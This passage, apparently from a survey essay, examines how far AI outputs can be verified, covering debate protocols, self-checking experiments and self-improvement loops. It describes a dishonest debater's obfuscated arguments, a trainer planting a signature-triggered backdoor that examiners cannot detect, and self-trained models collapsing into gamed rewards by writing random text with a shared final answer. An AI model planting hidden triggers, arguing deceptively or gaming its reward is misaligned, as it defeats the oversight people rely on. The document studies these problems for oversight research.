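Finally, the model has to find the proof. The model may have numerical evidence that a conjecture is probably true but no proof of it. As with Amin's gate, a more capable model should find more proofs that the same checker can accept. For claims with a formal statement, this is evidence against the capability claim, unless a stronger model's new claims grow faster than its ability to prove them.

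### When the standard is human judgement

Whether a contract protects a client depends on what a competent lawyer would say about it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical theory does not cover such cases because it assumes that the whole computation has a mathematical definition, while here some steps consist of asking a person. Theorists represent the person as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. The verifier should need far fewer queries than doing the whole task would take.

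Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no interactive proof can do this for every computation that uses an oracle. For example, suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its clauses are. A single bad clause could be anywhere, so a reviewer who reads only a few hundred clauses will probably miss it.

They avoid this problem by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose ε is 1%. The prover reports all 10,000 judgements, and the verifier asks a person about a random sample of them. If more than 1% of the reported judgements are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If fewer than 1% are wrong, they can't affect the outcome. The verifier uses interactive proofs to check the rest of the computation, including whether the prover asked the right questions.

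The number of queries therefore depends mainly on ε, not on the size of the task, at least in the most efficient version of the protocol. That version is sound only against provers with realistic computing power, because it relies on cryptography. Other versions are sound against any prover but require the verifier to do more work.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one person's answer isn't worth much. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps with careless errors but not with errors that most people share. It also can't make every task robust, because some results do depend on a single detail, such as a clause that ruins a contract.

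### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one debater claims that a million-step computation gives a certain result. The other says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Unlike the classical interactive proofs for such problems, this works even if some of the steps are human judgements.

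The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real ones can run into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that x isn't prime. The dishonest one claims it is prime, divides the numbers below x into intervals, and says of each interval that it contains no factor of x. The honest debater knows one of these statements is false but can't tell which without factoring x, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

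*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. The process repeats until the remaining question is small enough for the human judge. When the prover correctly identifies an error in the estimator's probabilities, it gains points that depend on the size of the error.

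In the prime number example, suppose there are ten intervals and nobody knows which contains the factor. The estimator gives each statement a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little.

The honest prover's guarantee requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. In a mathematical proof that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10.

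Let d be the number of levels in the argument. The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is ρ-stable, expects to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- Against any prover, some estimator limits the average score to the prover's share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η. This holds even if the argument is unstable.

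A prover with stable arguments therefore does best by answering correctly. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even if they are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

The theorem does not yet give a practical guarantee. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest prover's guaranteed score is only 1/4,096, so training might need thousands of debates for a useful signal. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. Fewer subclaims would reduce it, but the protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so developers would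 have to hope that training finds something similar.

The theorem's guarantee holds on average across questions, so it supports using debate to train a model more than to certify a particular answer. The proofs are also easy to get wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

Debate and Chen and colleagues' protocol both treat the judge's answers as the standard of truth. In prover-estimator debate, the "correct" answer is whatever follows from the judge's rulings on the small questions, so if those rulings share a bias, the protocol rewards the prover for reproducing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, while a human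 reviewer may make mistakes. Neither theory predicts how well real people will judge, and in experiments, oversight became less reliable as the capability gap between the overseer and the system grew.

### Faults that an examiner cannot find

An outside examiner who inspects a whole model, rather than its individual answers, may be unable to find a fault that the trainer planted. In 2022 cryptographers showed that a trainer can hide such a fault from any efficient examination, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that changes the model's output when small details of the input contain a valid signature. An examiner without the key can't produce such an input, and random tests have almost no chance of including one.

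An examiner who can read this model's code might notice the added component. But for some simple kinds of model, the cryptographers hid the fault so well that even an examiner with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the model from a clean one. A more capable examiner would have no advantage unless it could break the cryptography. The result concerns deliberately planted faults, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces faults this hard to find.

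Checking each answer still works if someone has planted a fault in the model. If the model that computes greatest common divisors had such a fault, whoever held the key could make it give a wrong answer, but the verifier would reject that answer because no proof of it would exist. A bank that uses a model to approve loans doesn't have this protection, because nobody has written a formal definition of a correct decision.

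## Experiments on models checking their own and each other's answers

A bank with no formal definition of a good loan can still ask a language model to judge each decision. As models improve, they tend to get better at spotting errors, but the errors they make also tend to get subtler, and how much the judge helps depends on both. Researchers have measured these two effects mainly on questions with known answers, where they can check both the answer and the judge's verdict on it.

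### What a check adds

In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap for a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f,g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f),

where J is the average score of the answers. If every answer is simply right or wrong, J is the accuracy. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible there, and then averages over questions:

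relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 50% to 60%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 20%. A rise from 90% to 92% is a gap of 2 points, but the relative gap is also 20%.

Both measures depend on the generator's accuracy as well as the verifier's skill. For a single question, let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate), and n the true negative rate. The verifier accepts a share A = pt + (1 − p)(1 − n) of all answers, and a little algebra gives

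gap = p(1 − p)(t + n − 1) / A,

relative gap = p(t + n − 1) / A.

Filtering therefore helps only if t + n is above 1. For example, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones does not improve accuracy. In the next table, the generator improves while the verifier stays the same, with t at 90% and n at 40%.

| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
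|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 points | 9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 20% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 points | 29% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points | 32% |

The relative gap more than triples, and the absolute gap rises and then falls, even though the verifier's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same. A trend in either measure is therefore weak evidence about how well models judge answers.

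### Self-checking from small models to large ones

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from a base model (one without the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant) and had the same model judge each answer. They tested seven model families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In one method, the model explained its opinion and gave a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8. These are the results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

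| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% |

Part of the growth in the relative gap comes from the smaller number of errors, because from 4 billion parameters upwards the absolute gap stays at about 2 points while the error rate halves. According to the formula, a verifier of constant skill would raise the relative gap by a factor of at most 1.5 between the 4-billion and 72-billion models. It actually more than doubled, so the largest model probably does judge better. The 14- and 32-billion models show no clear sign of this. (The calculation treats all questions as alike, so it is only rough.)

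The verification method often mattered more than model size. When the researchers instead kept the fifth of answers that the model rated most likely to be "Correct", the 7-billion model gained 7.4 points and the 14-billion model lost 5.6. Three methods each gave the largest Qwen-2 model a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65. A single model can therefore provide checks with different coverage, which is consistent with Spivack's diversity theorem. Some families of chat models, the kind most people use, did not show the growth in the relative gap.

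No model gained as much as one percentage point from checking its own answers to 3,610 trivia questions, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact cannot recognise it either.

The results on Sudoku are more surprising. No known method solves large Sudoku puzzles quickly, but anyone can check a finished grid by making sure that no row, column or box repeats a number. Yet on 288 small puzzles, with four rows and four columns, most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. The largest Qwen-2 model rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, and the largest Qwen-1.5 and Llama-3.1 models also improved, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model did not. A short program can check these grids perfectly, so the theoretical difficulty of a check is a poor guide to whether a given model can do it.

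When Qwen-1.5 models trained repeatedly on the GSM8K answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size tested, so larger models did not keep improving for longer either.

Song and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew with verifier size and shrank with generator size. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to errors that are harder to detect. But above about 50% accuracy, the gap also shrinks when the generator makes fewer errors, as the first table shows, so the true negative rate is a better test of whether the errors are harder to catch.

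### How detectable a stronger model's errors are

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this rate using 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated true negative rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

One of the verifiers, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subjects. The share of correct answers that the verifiers accepted changed much less, rising slightly as generators improved.

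Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to notice. Strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues had another model classify the errors, and it found fewer superficial errors in the stronger generators' solutions.

The fall from 68% to 17% may exaggerate the effect of capability. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share blind spots. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and a correct answer marked wrong lowers the measured true negative rate. These cases probably make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. But neither explanation easily accounts for a trend across so many verifiers.

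Verifiers in these experiments often solved the problem again and compared their own answer with the one they were judging. When they rejected right answers to hard problems, 39% of their explanations contained a mistake in their own solution. This helps explain why models that solved more problems also judged answers better, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the true positive and true negative rates levelled off at about 65%, even for the most capable verifiers in the study.

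GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank as the generators became stronger, because both missed most of the stronger generators' errors. Checking did narrow the differences in accuracy between generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

### Marking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested many verifiers on the same set of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, mostly proofs, to 80 recent competition problems. Then 52 annotators spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct, and any step that relied on an earlier error counted as wrong.

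Twenty-nine models judged the same steps. The published percentages imply that 42 solutions were correct and 158 were wrong, and give these counts for six of the verifiers:

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Wrong solutions rejected (of 158) | Correct share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 69% |
| o3 | 38 | 120 | 50% |
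| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 32 | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 26 | 24% |

Without any check, 21% of the solutions were correct. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B approved nearly all of the solutions, so their checks added very little, but GPT-5's approval was strong evidence that a solution was correct. In this comparison, more capable verifiers were much better at catching the errors of leading models.

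GPT-5 rejected 148 wrong solutions, but the first step it marked as wrong was the actual first error in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it rejected the solution at least partly for the wrong reason.

Of the three models that wrote solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest at solving the problems, and all three found its errors the easiest to catch. This agrees with the results of Zhou and colleagues. But the most capable generator, GPT-5, didn't make the hardest errors to detect. It produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both models had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors.

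Pandit and colleagues see grounds for optimism in their finding that, for most problems, models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so the two shares would be equal. The finding therefore shows that the models flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones, but not that checking a proof is easier than writing one.

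### Picking the best of eight attempts

Jain argues more directly that self-checking falls behind as models improve. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among its eight attempts at each of the 86 AIME problems, it got about six more problems right than random choice would have, but chose wrong answers on another eleven that it had solved in at least one attempt. Its gain was 36% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash. The better generator had the larger selection gap, but two models from different companies can't establish a trend, because they differ in much more than capability.

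The selection gap can also widen when a model's judgement stays the same. GPT-5.4-mini picked a correct attempt on 36 (77%) of the 47 problems for which it had one. If it produced at least one correct attempt for all 86 problems and still picked correctly 77% of the time, its selection gap would grow from 11 problems to 20. The gap can keep widening only while the problems remain hard for the model. It eventually has to close, because a model whose attempts are nearly all correct has few wrong ones to pick. Pandit and colleagues cite a score of over 96.5% for GPT-5 Pro on the 2024 AIME. If that was its accuracy on a single attempt, choosing at random would leave a selection gap of at most 3.5 points.

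Jain's other conclusion, that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator, rests on only a gain of three problems and a loss of two. But it is consistent with Song and colleagues' mixed pairings, in which smaller verifiers sometimes failed to improve a larger model's answers.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

A model may be unusually bad at noticing its own errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. They gave five sets of questions to six small open models, only some of them built for medicine. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a new conversation.

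On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To test whether the models were just lenient in general, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. They then adjusted for differences in how readily each verifier accepted answers and how plausible each generator's errors were. After this adjustment, every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors.

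An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by an odds ratio of 2.3 gives a 78% chance that it accepts its own error, and an odds ratio of 8.5 gives 93%.

A likely explanation for the result is that the models made the same mistake twice. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of the cases where the first answer was known to be wrong. Deliberate favouritism can't explain the result, because the models weren't told whose answers they were judging. Many verdicts also didn't depend on the details of the image. After the researchers swapped in the most similar image from the same set, the models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted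 before, and 70% of the right ones.

Errors of this kind can persist when a model uses its own verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues had each model revise its answers over five rounds in response to its own judgements. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the answers that began wrong were still wrong at the end, and the model approved them. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were correct by the end.

A more specific check helped. The model identified a visible difference that would separate an answer from an alternative, instead of judging whether the answer was right. In a new conversation, it looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The underlying counts imply that the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell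 slightly, from about 57% to about 54%. A more developed version, MirageCheck, reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hid the original answer. It needs no outside model or answer key, so asking the same model a better question can provide some of the benefit that people expect from a second verifier.

These figures don't describe language models in general. In a comparison using five of the models, wrong answers passed the check 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. All six models are small by current standards, and the study doesn't show whether models' preference for their own errors grows or shrinks with capability.

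### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues found a near-zero gap on trivia, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can check at least some facts. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a made-up medicine cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. As training went on, they asked each model to supply the fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed version was right.

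Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could supply them. With more training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed as both approached their maximum. Further training on unrelated facts could reopen it, because the ability to supply the facts declined faster than the ability to recognise them.

Davidson and colleagues call the difference between the two accuracies a generation-verification gap too, but it isn't the gain from filtering. The difference can be small because a model does both tasks badly or because it does both well. GPT 5.4 could neither recall nor recognise most old lottery numbers, and it could do both for recent share prices. Basketball scores fell in between. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score about half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. When the difference shrinks because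 a model has seen a fact more often, its verification has improved too, so a shrinking difference is not evidence for the capability claim.

Those basketball rates probably don't hold for the model's own answers. If they did, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge wrong answers that the models themselves had produced. A model's own wrong answers are already plausible to it, which may explain why the basketball study found useful verification of facts and Song and colleagues found almost none.

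Models also had trouble rejecting outdated answers. After the researchers retrained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Nothing in the training had indicated that the old answer was now wrong. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a milder form of this with the American music charts, where they were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given position if that song had held the position in a neighbouring week.

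Extra reasoning didn't make the models much better at checking facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong. But Pandit and colleagues found that more reasoning made gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, much better at verifying the olympiad proofs. A model can find an error in a proof by working through it again, but it can't work out a fact it doesn't know, such as the score of a basketball game.

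### Mistakes that different judges share

Collecting more judgements helps only if they don't all contain the same errors. Pandit and colleagues took up to 16 quick judgements of each proof step from gpt-oss-20B and used the majority verdict, which was hardly better than a single judgement. They suggest that checking a proof needs sustained attention to one step after another. Another possible explanation is that the model missed the same errors each time. Jain likewise found that choosing the most common of a model's eight answers did not solve the selection problem.

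A second model is a more independent checker than the model that gave the answer, but not a fully independent one. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, where each was over 90% accurate. Both models got the same question wrong more than twice as often as chance would predict. Suppose each model is wrong on 8% of questions. If their errors were independent, the second model would also be wrong on 8% of the questions the first got wrong. Doubling that rate gives 16%, so the second model would still be right on 84% of those questions, which makes it a useful check. But anyone who assumed independence, as the method of Saad-Falcon and colleagues commonly does, would expect half as many joint failures as actually occur.

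Some overlap in two models' errors is inevitable because some questions are harder than others. If few websites list the share prices for a certain date, both models are likely to get those prices wrong, even if they have nothing else in common.

A single pair of models also can't show whether models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Testing that would require comparing many pairs at different levels of ability and adjusting for accuracy, since two models that are each right 99% of the time will agree on nearly everything. If errors become more similar, a second model will be a less independent check over time, and ground-truth labels will matter more.

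### Better judges against subtler errors

Verifiers catch far more errors as they become more capable, but far fewer as the model generating the answers does. On a fixed set of proofs, the true negative rate for individual steps rose from 10% with Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier to 79% with GPT-5. With a fixed verifier, Zhou and colleagues found that the rate fell from 68% to 17% as the generator improved. When a model checks its own answers, both effects occur together as it improves, so neither result predicts what will happen to self-verification.

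Different measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. Suppose a newer model raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, but its errors are subtler and its true negative rate on its own answers falls from 40% to 35%. If both models accept 90% of their right answers, the absolute gap falls from 10 points to 4.7, but the relative gap rises from 20% to 24%. Self-checking has then got worse by the true negative rate and the absolute gap, but better by the relative gap.

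The most direct test of the capability claim would measure the true negative rate of successive versions of one model, each judging its own answers to new problems. Experts would have to mark the answers, which becomes more work as models improve. In the olympiad study, 158 of the 200 solutions were wrong, and each solution took about 90 minutes to mark. If a model were wrong on only 5% of such problems, collecting 158 wrong solutions would take about 3,160 solutions and 4,700 hours of marking, not including time to review the marks.

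## Experiments on self-improvement and where it stops

In a self-improvement loop, each version of a model is trained on the answers that the previous version judged correct. How far the model can improve depends on how long its judgement keeps adding something that its answers lack.

### The arithmetic of a round

If the new version reproduced the accepted answers perfectly, it would be exactly as accurate as they are. In practice it copies them imperfectly, so

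accuracy after a round = accuracy before + generation-verification gap − training loss.

In this invented example, the model always accepts 90% of its right answers, and training loses one percentage point per round. The true negative rate falls over the rounds.

| Round | Accuracy before | True negative rate | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 59.0% |
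| 2 | 59.0% | 25% | 63.3% | 4.3 points | 62.3% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 10% | 62.3% | 0 points | 61.3% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/(1 − n), where t is the true positive rate and n the true negative rate. This factor is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in round 1 and 0.9/0.9 = 1 in round 3, where filtering doesn't help and the training loss makes the model worse. Even a poor verifier, with a true negative rate of 40%, would have raised accuracy to about 75% after three rounds and eventually to a plateau near 97% if that rate hadn't fallen.

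However, training tends to lower the verifier's true negative rate. The wrong answers in the training set are the ones the verifier failed to catch, so the new version of the model learns to produce more of that kind. The rate can therefore fall even if the verifier stays the same. This may be why Song and colleagues saw the gap almost vanish within two or three rounds.

Under the formula, a round can gain more than the gap only if the training loss is negative. This might happen if the model learns something from its answers to one question that helps it with another.

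### What sets the ceiling

Processing a model's own outputs cannot create information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that self-improvement instead works by making existing knowledge easier to reach. A model can quickly calculate how probable it considers any given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can take an infeasible amount of computation. Training can do some of that search in advance.

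They call this sharpening. A sharpened model gives, at least approximately, the answer that the original model scores highest, using a score such as the logarithm of the answer's probability. In one test, the researchers drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the standard method of choosing the most probable next word at each step.

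Suppose a model answers a question with 17 in 50% of attempts, 19 in 30% and 23 in 20%, and gives the most common answer the highest score. Sharpening makes it answer 17 every time. If 17 is right, accuracy on that question rises from 50% to 100%, and if 19 is right, it falls from 30% to zero. On this account, overall accuracy can rise no higher than the share of questions for which the original model's highest-scoring answer is right. Filtering can reach that limit only if those answers appear in the samples, and an answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts takes about a thousand attempts to find. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid some of this sampling.

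A different account lets the verifier improve during training. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, write Uₛ for the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and Uᵥ for its uncertainty about the answers it selects from several attempts. Lower values are supposed to mean greater capability. With G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, they assume that

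dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b) and dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b),

where α is larger than β. Both kinds of answer improve, but the ordinary ones improve faster, so G shrinks exponentially towards b/k. The solver's final uncertainty is

Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − (α/(α − β)) · (G(0) − b/k).

For example, let Uₛ start at 10 and Uᵥ at 6, with b = 0. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver ends at 6, the verifier's starting level. If α is three times β, the solver and verifier both end at 4. The ceiling therefore depends on the initial gap and on how much the verifier improves.

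The researchers fitted these curves to ten rounds of training on several small models, and the curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. One model, Phi-4-mini, improved from 30.3% to 45.1% on the mathematics problems it trained on. But exponential curves fit many processes that level off, so the good fit is weak evidence about the cause. Oddly, the equations also imply that a worse starting model can finish better. If the solver in the example starts at 12 instead of 10, with the same verifier and α still three times β, it ends at 3 instead of 4.

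A more serious problem is that Uₛ measures confidence rather than correctness. A model can also lower its uncertainty by becoming certain of wrong answers, which happened in longer experiments.

### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for every solution whose answer matched the most common one. The model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on peaked at roughly double its starting level. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched the accuracy the model reached when trained on the true answers.

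The remaining set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. All 32 solutions to a problem earned the reward if they agreed, so the model could earn it without solving the problem.

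*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-generated reward. Even the most stable settings tested led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer produced very short answers, because each additional word lowers the total probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word produced repetition, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

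Their theory of majority voting resembles sharpening. If training reached its optimum in every round, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor each time. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, whether or not it is right. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. The theorem assumes that the probability keeps rising, but this doesn't quite prove that it approaches 100%, since it could level off at 60%, for example. When the researchers trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse on only three.

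Two other papers help to explain the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance fell. Training became stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority answers, which is good evidence that those answers caused the collapse. However, removing them required knowing the true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. A loop is therefore most likely to mislead a model on hard problems, where the model most needs to improve.

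Several methods can delay or avoid collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, checking the model against the true answers to 1% of the problems was enough to stop training near peak performance. Training also stayed stable when all the majority answers came from the original model and were never updated. Using only the easiest third of the problems worked too, even when the researchers picked those by how often the model's answers agreed. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on at most 128 problems avoided collapse, but training on 512 or more did not. Of these methods, only early stopping needs outside labels, and it needs very few. The others restrict what the model can learn from.

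### Why wrong majority answers can be harmless

The early gains from training on majority answers are surprisingly close to those from training on true answers, even though many of the majority answers are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this by noting that each training step adds up the changes from a batch of hundreds of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If wrong rewards push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, while the right ones reinforce one another.

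Randomly flipped rewards show how this works. Suppose every solution should receive a reward r of 0 or 1, and each reward has a probability ε of being flipped. The expected reward is

(1 − 2ε)r + ε.

Training compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so the added ε cancels out. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected change to the model is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

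Reward errors are much more harmful if they follow a pattern. The researchers flipped a similar share of rewards by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. They measured the similarity between the resulting training direction and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With about 20% of rewards flipped, the similarity was about 1 for random flips and 0.29 for patterned ones. With 31% flipped by the rule, it was below zero, so training pushed the model slightly the wrong way. For majority voting, the similarity was indistinguishable from 1 on all five models tested.

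Even so, the model that trained on true answers ended up ahead. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, 20 training steps had these effects on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Reward | Gain in single-attempt accuracy | Gain in accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

This fits the sharpening account fairly well, because training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by majority. But sharpening each question separately can't explain all the results. Among the hardest problems, the original model had a wrong majority answer on 66, and training on other problems corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. He et al. also saw models improve on new problems after training on 32 problems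 for which almost every majority answer was wrong. The original model's majority answers therefore don't strictly limit what it can learn, although both experiments gave only modest evidence of how far a self-improvement loop can go beyond them.

Wilson and colleagues trained for far fewer steps than the models in the other experiments took to collapse. They did find that errors at successive steps were slightly related, so they built up faster than random errors would. Their account also suggests an explanation for the collapse, which they did not test. A habit of giving the same answer to every problem is an error that all problems share, so a larger batch would not cancel it.

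### Training a model to judge

If a loop stops because the verifier has nothing left to add, training the verifier might help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, one to solve mathematics problems and the other only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They then tested both versions on six sets of problems and on judging another model's solutions.

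| Parameters | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to judge | Verdicts correct: before training | Verdicts correct: trained to solve | Verdicts correct: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only on judging solved about as many problems as models trained on solving, and their solutions were much shorter. The largest model used about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the largest model's score to 40.3%.

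Training to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's judgement and worsened the middle one's, which supports the worry that generation outpaces verification. But the same training improved the largest model's judgement almost as much as training for judgement did. Although three models from one family can't establish a trend, these results give no reason to think that the imbalance grows with size.

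The experiment relied on external verification, not self-certification. A simple program compared each solution with a reference answer, and the model was rewarded when its verdict matched the program's. The model learned to judge well from ground-truth labels, just as models learn to answer well in ordinary training. The results show that labels can improve a model's judgement, which might then be useful on problems without labels. The researchers didn't test whether a self-improvement loop could run on that judgement alone.

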